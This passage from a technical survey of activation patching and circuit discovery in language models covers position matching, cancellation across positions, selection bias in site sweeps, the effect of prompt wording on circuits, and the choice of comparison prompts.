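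Matching by role avoids both errors, but it leaves "Col", "os" and "se" with no matching token. Later tokens can still attend to them after a patch at "um", so a weak effect doesn't show that the name is unimportant. In GPT-2, an activation moved from index 3 to index 5 may also carry the position vector for index 3. Using landmark names with the same number of tokens avoids these problems, but it limits which names a researcher can test.

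In some tasks, the important token has no fixed index. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8". The final number is how many times the target letter, the one after the bar, occurs before the bar. The strings have 7 to 31 characters, so the target letter can be anywhere from the 5th character to the 29th. Averaging activations at index 10 across strings would mix target letters with bars and with letters the model has to count. Counting from the end finds the target letter, which always comes just before the colon, but its earlier occurrences have no fixed position from either end.

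Huang and colleagues therefore patched by role. They took activations from a string with one letter changed before the bar, and patched one attention output after another:

- When they patched the target letter in the first layer, this accounted for the whole effect on the answer. Patching the colon in the second layer then added almost nothing.
- When they started with the colon in the second layer, that patch accounted for the whole effect, and patching the target letter added nothing.

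We would expect this if the first layer gathers the count at the target letter and the second layer copies it to the colon. Patching either step replaces the count, so also patching the other makes no difference.

### Adding up effects across positions

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe carries out a task. Automatic methods for finding circuits often give each connection a single score by adding up its effects at all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that this can cause:

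- **Cancellation.** A connection with an effect of +100 at one token and −95 at another gets a score of 5, so it looks unimportant.
- **Overestimation.** A connection with an effect of 15 at each of ten tokens gets a score of 150 and outranks one with an effect of 100 at a single token.

Adding across positions can also merge two mechanisms. If a connection does one job at a name and another at the last token, the circuit shows only one connection.

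To measure cancellation, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small twice, once by the sum of their signed effects across positions and once by the sum of the absolute values. The two top 1% lists differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method from different subsets of the data. A similar test for overestimation gave 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

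Their solution is to score each connection separately at each position. Patching every connection would take too long, so they estimate its effect:

estimated effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the output metric responds to small changes in the activation. For connections between positions, the method replaces one query, key or value, recomputes the attention head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the metric's gradient with respect to it.

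For prompts of unequal length, one method divides the text into spans that have the same role in every prompt. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the subject span. The method adds up the effects between the tokens of two spans, averages the totals over all prompts, and builds a circuit from the spans. To test the circuit, it maps the spans back to tokens.

They tried this on three tasks:

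| Task | What the model has to do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small, Llama 3 8B |
| Greater-Than | complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small |
| Winobias | say which of two professions a pronoun refers to | Llama 3 8B |

The Winobias test used sentences on which a gender stereotype led the model to the wrong answer. Faithfulness was how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's when everything outside the circuit was disabled. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on all three tasks. In a first test on Greater-Than, position-aware circuits matched the older method with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

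The older method includes a connection at every position or at none. A position-aware circuit can start with the same connections and drop them at the positions where they are unnecessary, so we should expect it to be somewhat smaller. The size of the reduction is more informative, because there would be little to drop if each connection mattered equally at every position.

The choice of spans is part of the experimental setup and can affect how faithful a circuit is. When a language model chose the spans for the Greater-Than task from the text alone, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits built on these spans were less faithful than those built on human experts' spans. When the researchers also showed it which tokens most influenced GPT-2's answer, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the experts had, and the circuits were about as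 faithful as those built on the experts' spans.

Opposite effects can still cancel within a span because the method adds up the effects there. All prompts must also have the same spans in the same order, so the researchers split the indirect-object prompts into two datasets according to which name came first.

Differences in tokenization can make a model look incapable of a task. Llama 3 8B scored 0% on Greater-Than, which Haklay and colleagues attribute to its tokenizer. The tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, but the prompt ends after the year's first two digits. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether Llama can compare years.

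### Different tokens to predict

Averages over positions can also mislead because each position asks the model to predict a different kind of token. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, give an example in which this made early layers seem especially important for mathematics. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each activation 20% of the way towards its average over many texts. They then measured the damage, meaning the drop in accuracy, on solutions to math problems and on Wikipedia articles:

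interaction = (early damage on math − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on math − late damage on Wikipedia)

The main analysis compared the model's top prediction at each position with the token three places ahead, not the next one. The table shows the interaction for all tokens, for whitespace tokens, and for the remaining tokens. A positive value suggests that the early layers matter more for math.

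| Model | All tokens | Whitespace | All except whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.025 | +0.52 | −0.025 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.043 | +0.82 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.042 | +0.72 | −0.013 |

The positive result comes entirely from whitespace, which makes up less than 10% of the tokens to predict in the math solutions. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70–91% of positions in these texts, whatever the correct token was. Where a space was correct, accuracy rose from about 2% to 79–95%. The formula counts this rise as negative damage to the late layers, which makes the early layers look more important by comparison.

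The effect did not depend on where the whitespace was in the text. When the researchers matched whitespace positions across the two kinds of text, the whitespace interaction was still between +0.45 and +0.79. The overall interaction also remained between +0.027 and +0.040 when they made the disturbances equally large in both, so it was not caused by a stronger disturbance of the math texts.

Another control shuffled the worked reasoning while keeping the same tokens. Content words showed no positive effect in any model, but they had shown none in the original order either, so this result is less informative. It would be more useful to know whether the whitespace effect survives shuffling.

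The paper emphasises that the two kinds of text contain different shares of whitespace, but its figures suggest that this difference alone explains little. If both had the math solutions' mix of tokens, the interaction would still be between +0.02 and +0.05. With Wikipedia's mix, it would be slightly negative in two models and slightly positive in Gemma. The result also depends on which tokens the disturbed models fall back on. They tend to fall back on a space in math texts and on other tokens, such as a comma, in Wikipedia articles.

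A patching study that averages over many positions could have the same problem. If researchers record the token to be predicted alongside each result, they can check for this later without rerunning the model.

### The position of the hinted answer

In multiple-choice questions, a patch may seem to change the model's belief about the answer when it only changes which answer position the model tends to choose. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a study of misleading hints. The hints told a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint and chose the professor's option with it.

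The researchers copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They measured how much this restored the right answer's lead over the hinted answer, with scores limited to between 0 and 1. They then compared questions where the hint had changed the answer with matched questions where it had not. They used two of their seven tests to check whether the patching effect merely followed the position of the hinted answer. One of these two tests used the text after the model's reasoning.

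Restoration was no greater on the changed questions in either test, so neither test shows that answer position explains the hint's influence.

The restoration score also makes the comparison difficult because, like the normalised effect, it is inflated by a small denominator. If the hint lowers the lead on an unchanged question only from 3.0 to 2.9, a patch that restores that 0.1 scores 1, while a patch that moves the lead by 3 on a changed question may score only 0.5. The researchers likewise warn against taking their negative results as evidence that the mechanism is weaker on the changed questions.

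### Choosing the strongest position after a sweep

The only positive result among the seven tests came from a sweep over 144 sites (six layers at each of the last 24 tokens), using 33 changed questions and 33 matched controls. Patching the selected sites together gave a negative result, and so did a test on questions not used to select them.

Picking the site with the largest measured effect inflates the estimate of that effect, because noise probably raised the measurement. If none of 144 independent sites had a real effect, the largest measured effect would still average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 0.08, that is an apparent effect of 0.21. Effects at neighbouring tokens and layers are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

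A researcher can correct for this by making every choice about the site, including the layer and the token, on one set of questions and measuring the site's effect on another, because the favourable noise doesn't carry over. In another of the seven tests, the researchers chose candidate layers on separate questions but still picked the best layer and position for each test question, so some of the bias remained.

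Choosing the best site separately for each question can produce very high success rates. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve math problems step by step and saved the activation at every token of the reasoning. They inserted one activation at a time at the end of a prompt that asked for only the final answer. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of questions for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

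A single patch succeeded much less often, with an average success rate in LLaMA of between 18% and 33%, depending on the layer. Many attempts can add up to a high overall rate, as they can when Patchscopes is allowed to succeed at any target layer. Patching each token of a 150-token solution at 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. If these were independent, a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would give at least one success on about 99% of questions.

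Mehrafarin and colleagues also repeated successful patches with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer, so most of the successes depended on the activation's content. But 20.7% is a share of patches. The figure to compare with 99.5% would be the share of questions that at least one random vector solves, which could be much higher.

A patch could succeed just by making the model start to reason, so success doesn't show that the activation contained the solution. The target prompt includes the question, and LLaMA solves 84.6% of the problems when it is allowed to reason, compared with 8.7% when it has to answer directly.

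The results by position fit this explanation. In LLaMA, activations from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, and were more than twice as likely to produce a full worked solution. When the model could generate fewer than 25 tokens, activations from the last quarter recovered the most questions. The best source position therefore depends on how many tokens the model can generate.

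Selection matters less when a single site has to work for all questions. When the model had enough room to generate, the best site in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered 71% to 80% of questions, while the best site in any other quarter recovered at most 24%. The researchers chose and evaluated these sites on the same 1,300 or so questions, but with that many, the standard error is only about one percentage point, so selection can't explain the gap.

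A sweep over token positions, using 64 questions, determined where to insert the activations. The last token of the prompt was chosen because patching it most reduced the probability of the model's original answer. Damaging the model can also reduce that probability, so the chosen position isn't necessarily the one that best receives useful information.

### Computation at particular tokens

A strong effect at a few positions can also reflect how the model works. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion influences a model's judgment of whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. They kept the response fixed and compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the user's remark that the writer was to blame.

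To find candidate positions, the researchers trained a small network to edit the activations so that the predictions under one prompt matched those under the other. The most important edits were often at whitespace, punctuation and the words of the closing question. They then tested these positions by patching the original models' own activations. Patching both the question and the filler tokens (whitespace or punctuation, depending on the model) removed 16.2% of the difference between the predictions in Gemma 4 E4B and 19.3% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The effect was consistently larger than that of patching the same number of random tokens, by factors of about 2.3 to 8.1.

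The user's remark makes one prompt longer, so the token indices in the two prompts don't match. Im and colleagues lined up tokens by their position relative to the response. Since the closing question and the response are the same in both runs, this pairs tokens that have the same role and distance from the output.

The comparison with random tokens is fair only if those tokens also come after the user's remark, because patching tokens in the prompts' shared opening has no effect. More than 80% of the difference remained after the patch, so the question and filler tokens carry only part of the remark's influence.

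In the character-counting transformer, the computation is much more concentrated. Patching the target letter or the colon accounted for the whole effect on average across the test set, even though their indices varied with string length. A site that showed the largest effect in a sweep by chance would be unlikely to keep that effect across so many new inputs.

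## Prompt wording and the circuits that patching finds

Rewording a decoding prompt can change how a model describes an activation, and rewording the prompt under study can change which parts of the model patching identifies as important. Studies disagree about the size of the second effect. In one study, different sentence patterns for the same grammar task led to circuits with almost nothing in common. In another, rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much as using different data did. Some of the disagreement arises because the two studies changed their prompts by very different amounts.

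### Overlap and faithfulness

To compare two circuits, researchers usually count the edges (connections between components) that they share:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60 of them, they contain 140 distinct edges in total. Their overlap is 60/140, or 43%, although each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. Equal-sized circuits with a 75% overlap share about 86% of their edges.

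Whether a 43% overlap between the circuits found with two wordings is high or low depends on two baselines. The first is the overlap between random circuits. If each contains a fraction p of the model's edges, they overlap by about p / (2 − p), which is 0.5% for circuits with 1% of the edges and 33% for circuits with half of them. The second is the overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data. Edge scores are estimates, so the halves give somewhat different circuits even when the task and the wording are the same. An overlap of 43% between wordings is therefore evidence that the wording matters if the halves overlap by 90%, but not if they overlap by 45%.

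Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers. The model reads the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries the value it had on the corrupted prompt. Then

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Each term is a score, such as the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Faithfulness is thus the normalised effect of patching a whole circuit at once. (Haklay and colleagues, in the previous section, instead counted how often the circuit's top answer matched the model's.)

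Like any normalised effect, faithfulness becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give the example of a multiple-choice question on which the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and a circuit 0.10. The formula gives about 2.2. Their alternative treats a deviation in either direction as an error:

adjusted faithfulness = 1 − |full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted|

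Negative results count as 0, which is also the score of the circuit in the example.

Two circuits whose edges overlap little can both be faithful if the model has several routes to the same answer, or if many edges each contribute a little and any large enough subset of them reproduces the model's behavior.

### How much the circuit changes

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. For example, the model should prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural verb after "The books on the table". They built 1,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates, found a separate circuit for each prompt, and compared the circuits. The circuits fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The template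 also affected the circuits in Pythia-160M, and in both models when the task was indirect object identification or Greater-Than.

Random noise in the edge scores is unlikely to explain the two groups, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. The split may instead reflect differences between the templates, which are not paraphrases of one another. In six of the 15 templates, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", which might continue "knows". In the other nine it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so attention has to carry information about whether the noun is singular or plural to the position where the model answers. Any model would need partly different connections for these two tasks. Wu and colleagues do not say which templates belong to which group, so it remains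 open whether this difference explains the split.

The study by Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made smaller changes. It concerns AI judges, which are language models that grade texts. The models rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, or how far one sentence follows from another. The researchers traced each circuit with the position-aware method from the previous section and then repeated this with two new versions of the prompt:

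- The first version reworded the instruction. For example, "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" became "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5."
- The second version also renamed the fields, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:" and "Premise:" became "Statement A:", and it rephrased the question further.

On the entailment task in Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit of the 200 highest-scoring edges found with the reworded instruction overlapped with the original by 74.9%. Circuits of the same size from two halves of the data overlapped by 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. The table gives the overlaps for the top 100 edges on all six combinations of model and task.

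| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Instruction reworded | Fields also renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, entailment | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B, entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |
| **Average** | **65%** | **62%** | **42%** |

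As Feldhus and colleagues say, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much, on average, as resampling the data. But in four of the six individual rows, the reworded prompt gave an overlap 8 to 18 percentage points lower than the two halves of the data did.

The researchers call the overlap between halves a ceiling, but two rows exceed it. This can happen because the halves contain different sentences, and each has only half as many. Rewording the instruction leaves the sentences unchanged, so much of the sampling noise should be the same in both circuits. If the wording had no effect, the overlap could be close to 100%. The comparison therefore shows that the effect of rewording is modest, not that it is absent.

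Renaming the fields had a larger effect. The average overlap was 42%, within the 24–49% range that Feldhus and colleagues found between circuits for different judging tasks. The second version also changed the question, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the field names alone. The same components still appeared in many of the circuits, but with different connections among the top-scoring ones.

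Some prompts can also change a model's activations much more than others. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that instructions to adopt a persona noticeably changed the activations in about half of a model's layers, while minimal instructions did so in 5%. They measured the similarity of activations, not circuits, but the result is a reason not to treat all rewording as the same kind of change.

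### Noise in the edge scores

Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. In one case, on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, the circuit found on a question did not recover the model's behaviour on that question, but small circuits found on some of its "paraphrases" did. These paraphrases were other questions from the same dataset, with different names and sometimes different sentences.

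If the model used a different mechanism for each question, a circuit from another question should not do better than the question's own. Wu and Barez therefore blame the edge scores. Most methods score each edge separately, although an edge's effect can depend on which others are in the circuit. These methods also estimate the effect from gradients, which are noisy for a single prompt. The scores roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, but small errors determine which of the middling edges enter a circuit of fixed size.

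Wu and Barez propose a method that finds one circuit on a question and nine on paraphrases of it, tests all ten on the original question, and keeps the best. On MMLU, with paraphrases written by another language model, the selected circuits reached an average adjusted faithfulness of 0.6 with 1.3% of the edges of a small Llama model. Circuits found on the question alone needed about half of all edges to reach that level. Keeping the best of ten favours lucky matches, but for one randomly chosen question, 66 edges appeared in every circuit, including one found on 1,000 questions. These circuits had about 500 edges out of more than 32,000, so random circuits would almost certainly have had no edge common to all.

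Averaging the scores from a question and its nine paraphrases should cancel out some of the noise, but circuits based on the averages were no better than circuits based on the question alone. This result fits less well with the idea that noise hides a single mechanism. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. If so, some of the differences between the circuits are real.

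Scores can also be systematically wrong. A common method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient over those steps. Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equally long stages. The output rises by the same amount as the activation in the first and last stages but doesn't change in the middle one, so the activation's true contribution is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11, which ranks this edge above one that contributes 1.

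Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in that step, which gives the right answer in this example. In their tests, circuits found this way on different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much as circuits found with the older method, and often more. They also used this method to find the two groups of agreement circuits, so the particular error in the example did not cause the split.

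Changing the tracing method can alter a circuit more than changing the prompt's wording. Feldhus and colleagues traced the same prompts with a second version of their method that computes gradients by different rules, and the two sets of circuits overlapped by 42% on average. They also compared their method with ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time, on ten pairs of entailment prompts. The overlap was only 2–3%, though still several times higher than chance. In each comparison, both methods were run on the same prompts, so low overlap alone is poor evidence that a model has switched to another mechanism.

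### The same heads in different formats

Patching can also point to the same components in two formats while their activations carry different things. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this with function vectors, which summarise what a model has picked up from a few examples. A typical prompt lists pairs such as hot → cold and big → small and ends with "clean →", which the model should complete with "dirty". The researchers proceeded as follows:

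1. They corrupted the prompt by mismatching the pairs, as in house → cold and eagle → small.
2. They replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of "dirty".
3. They repeated this for every head, selected the heads with the largest effects, and added up the outputs of these heads at the last token. The sum is the function vector.

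The study covered seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in two sizes each.

Function vectors for different relations in the same format were very similar, while vectors for the same relation in open and multiple-choice formats were nearly orthogonal. Yet patching activations from one format into prompts in another identified the same heads as before. Comparing circuits would have missed this difference in what the heads carry, because circuit overlap only measures which components are involved.

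To find out whether the models also represent a relation independently of format, Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads by how similar their outputs were when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. The concept vector is the sum of the highest-ranked heads' outputs. At most four of the top 20 heads by this measure were also in the top 20 by patching.

The two kinds of vector also had different effects when the researchers added them to a new prompt, which mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate the word. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

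| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of the French words *sucré* and *doux*. This is one example, but across relations and models, function vectors generally had stronger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed.

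Patching selects heads that help produce the correct next token, which is an English word in one format, a French word in another and an option letter in the third. The output of these heads has to reflect the format, so the differences between function vectors are not a patching artifact. It would therefore be a mistake to patch in one format and conclude that the vector represents "antonym" in general. It would also be a mistake to dismiss heads that patching misses. Patching gave no sign of the heads behind the concept vector, and that vector had little effect on prompts without examples, but it did strengthen a relation already present in the prompt.

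### A changed baseline and a changed mechanism

Prompt wording can change how effective an intervention looks even if the heads involved do much the same thing. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues of how models handle a conflict between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". The replication confirmed the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, including that a few attention heads have a large influence on the outcome. The heads that promote the fact do so mainly by suppressing the copy.

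Dotsinski and colleagues then replaced "Redefine" with other words and, in another test, replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" For each wording, they multiplied two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by five. The second and third columns of the table show the share of factual answers among those that gave either the fact or the false statement. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how many times higher the odds of a factual answer were after the intervention.

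| Wording | Factual before | Factual after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.1% | 16 |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 |
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 |
| Redefine, with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% | 16 |

The researchers conclude that the intervention's effect depends largely on the opening word, since the result ranges from 31% to 50%. But the odds rose by a similar factor for most wordings, and by the largest factor for "Review", which had the lowest final percentage. The simplest reading is that the wording changes how strongly the model tends to copy in the first place, and that the two heads counteract copying to a similar extent whatever the wording.

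The last row needs more caution because the fact was the top answer for only 64% of all questions after the intervention, and the questions covered a partly different set of facts.

The subject matter of the prompts made a clearer difference. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics and asked which company makes a product. Many product names contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the original study's conclusion about where GPT-2 stores facts came partly from prompts that contained the answer. Dotsinski and colleagues found signs of the fact at the position of the product name in these domains, as the original study had reported. They found no such signs in prompts about arts and entertainment, where GPT-2 still gave the false answer most of the time after the intervention on the two heads.

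### One mechanism or several

Researchers draw two opposite conclusions when circuits differ between templates. According to the first, patching misdescribes one stable mechanism:

1. The model handles the task in the same way in every template.
2. Edge scores contain errors, and small errors can change which edges enter a circuit.
3. The circuits can therefore differ even though the mechanism does not.

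According to the second, which Wu and colleagues defend, the model uses several mechanisms, and each result is true of its template:

1. With the same method, circuits agree within a group of templates but hardly at all between groups.
2. Errors in the scores would reduce both kinds of agreement.
3. The model therefore uses different circuits for different templates.

The second argument depends on the errors being random. A systematic error, like that of EAP-IG in the example above, could distort every circuit from one template in the same way. Circuits from that template would then resemble each other and differ from those of other templates, even though the model used the same mechanism for all of them.

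The two sides may also mean different things by "the same mechanism". In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes criteria for saying that two models have the same circuit, such as whether the components do the same job, are in the same place, or interact with other components in the same way. These distinctions also apply to two templates in one model. Overlap measures only whether the same connections are involved, but a model could use one algorithm for both templates and carry it out with different heads.

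A researcher can test whether a circuit found on template A does the same job on template B by transferring it, which means running a template B prompt through the circuit. The two views make different predictions for this experiment and two others.

| Experiment | One mechanism, badly measured | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer A's circuit to B | works about as well as B's own circuit | recovers little of the behaviour on B |
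| Reduce the errors in the scores | overlap between templates rises to the level within a template | overlap rises within templates but stays low between them |
| Disable A's circuit | damages A and B about equally | damages A much more than B |

Wu and colleagues report the most direct transfer test, on two agreement prompts whose circuits overlapped by 12.6%. This overlap is low, but about 11 times what would be expected of random circuits of that size in GPT-2 small. The scores are the probability of the correct verb form minus the probability of the incorrect one.

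| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The senators circuit failed on the teachers prompt, as one would expect if there were several mechanisms. The teachers circuit mostly worked on the senators prompt. The negative score doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' claim that the failed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. The corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", calls for the opposite verb form, so a circuit with no effect would probably also score below zero. Distinguishing the two cases would require the score on the corrupted prompt, which they do not give. The test also uses only one pair of prompts, and the decisive noun is at the end of one and near the beginning of the other.

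Wu and Barez's results support the view that the model uses a shared mechanism across milder changes to the prompt. Their method works only because circuits found on paraphrases often transfer to the original question. But they report the best of ten circuits, and the average success of a transferred circuit would be more informative.

Feldhus and colleagues tested a compromise between the two views, in which a shared core makes the judgment and separate branches turn it into the requested format. They traced circuits for a 1-to-5 rating and for a yes-or-no question about the same texts, and treated the components found in both circuits as the core. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed for the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, three were in the core, nine were only in the rating circuit and five were only in the yes-or-no circuit. They then saved the core's activations from a text with a high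 rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt whose answer was negative.

In Qwen2.5 7B, this turned at least 99% of the answers positive on four of five tasks. But it changed most of the answers in only seven of the 24 combinations of model and task, and fewer than 10% in eleven. The successes show that activations from one format can work in another, although the inserted activations may have carried the content of the better text as well as the judgment. Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to branches that don't accept the inserted activations, but acknowledge that the core itself may depend on the format in those cases.

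Wu and colleagues still find two groups of agreement circuits with their more accurate scoring method, which counts in favour of several mechanisms, but they don't report whether the overlap between the groups changed compared with the older method. They also tested models trained to have very few non-zero weights, hoping this would force different templates to share a circuit, but the circuits did not merge. On two programming tasks, circuits from different templates overlapped by 31% and 39% in such a model, compared with 37% and 39% in an ordinary model with similar performance. Random circuits of this size would overlap by only about 3%, however, so these circuits had much more in common than the two groups of agreement circuits did.

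None of these studies disabled a complete circuit found with one template and measured the damage on another. The closest evidence is the intervention on GPT-2's two heads, which had a similar effect on the odds for every opening word. This suggests that changing a word or two leaves at least that part of the mechanism in place. The weaker effect in other domains suggests that it may not stay in place when the subject changes.

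The tests support a shared mechanism when only the wording of an instruction changes, and a partly different one when the new template moves the decisive word or asks for another kind of answer. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task because the number of templates is unlimited. That would follow if new templates kept producing new circuits, but their 15 sentence patterns produced only two groups, so a few circuits might cover most of the ways of posing the task.

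They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make the term precise, but the claim that a circuit generalises across its task would then be true by definition. It would be more informative to choose the templates in advance, find a circuit on each, and report the faithfulness of every circuit on every template. The comparison prompts would have to be equivalent across templates, because a circuit explains the difference between two prompts and can change if either prompt does.

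## The comparison prompt and the source of the patched activation

A patch can change the output only where activations differ between the two runs, so the comparison prompt determines which parts of the model an experiment can detect. The source of the inserted activation is a separate problem because, even if a clean activation restores the right answer, an unrelated activation or random numbers might have restored it too.

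### What a comparison leaves out

Heimersheim and Nanda describe three ways to study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark and the recall of its city. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language of the prompt, while recall of the fact may stay the same. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" traces whether the completion should be a city or a country.

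Patching can miss components that do the same work on both prompts. "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" both call for a country. Components that work out that the answer is a country should behave the same way in both runs, so patching won't find them even if the model needs them.

Changing a different word in the same sentence can also reveal different components. Zhang and Nanda studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They first changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching then missed most of the three known name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they changed the two names at the start instead, almost every method they tried found all three. They recommend corrupting different words in turn where the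 task allows it.

The comparison prompt also limits what some metrics can detect. After the change to the second "John", the model gave the original answer a probability of only 3% on average, so a head that works against the right answer could lower that probability by at most 3 percentage points. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects as changes in probability, they missed one of the two known heads that do this. When they instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.05% and they missed both. They found both heads with either comparison prompt when they used logit difference, which has no lower bound.

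### Swapping letters or swapping contents

Two comparison prompts can change the answer in the same way and still test different computations. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) shows this with multiple-choice questions. One of its prompts states that an object is white, asks for its colour and lists four lettered options. The table shows the first two options.

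| Prompt | First option | Second option | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) white | (B) grey | A |
| Letters swapped | (B) white | (A) grey | B |
| Contents swapped | (A) grey | (B) white | B |

Swapping the letters and swapping the contents both change the answer from A to B. When the letters are swapped, "white" stays in first place, so a component that only tracks the position of the right option should have the same activation on both prompts, and patching can't reveal it. Patching can detect such a component if the contents are swapped instead, because "white" moves to second place.

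Wong and colleagues argue that models use both kinds of information, one after the other. They trained linear probes to identify the right option in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, then reassigned the letters at random. At the line break after the last option, the middle-layer activations still indicated the right option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, late-layer activations indicated the letter but not the position. This suggests that the model first selects an option and then looks up its letter.

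Patching gives stronger evidence for the later step than for the earlier one. The researchers replaced only the part of the activation that the probe reads. With both comparison prompts, this had a large effect just before the answer and almost none at the line break after the last option. The probe can read the early selection at the line break, but this experiment doesn't show that the model uses it from there.

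They also patched the line break after each option, where a single direction indicates whether that option is right. The researcher has to choose whether to match options by letter, which copies the state of the original option A into the new option A, or by content, which copies the state of the original "white" into the new "white". The table gives the normalised effect of patching only this direction and of patching the whole activation.

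| Model and comparison | One direction, by letter | One direction, by content | Whole activation, by letter | Whole activation, by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters swapped | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Llama, contents swapped | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, letters swapped | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
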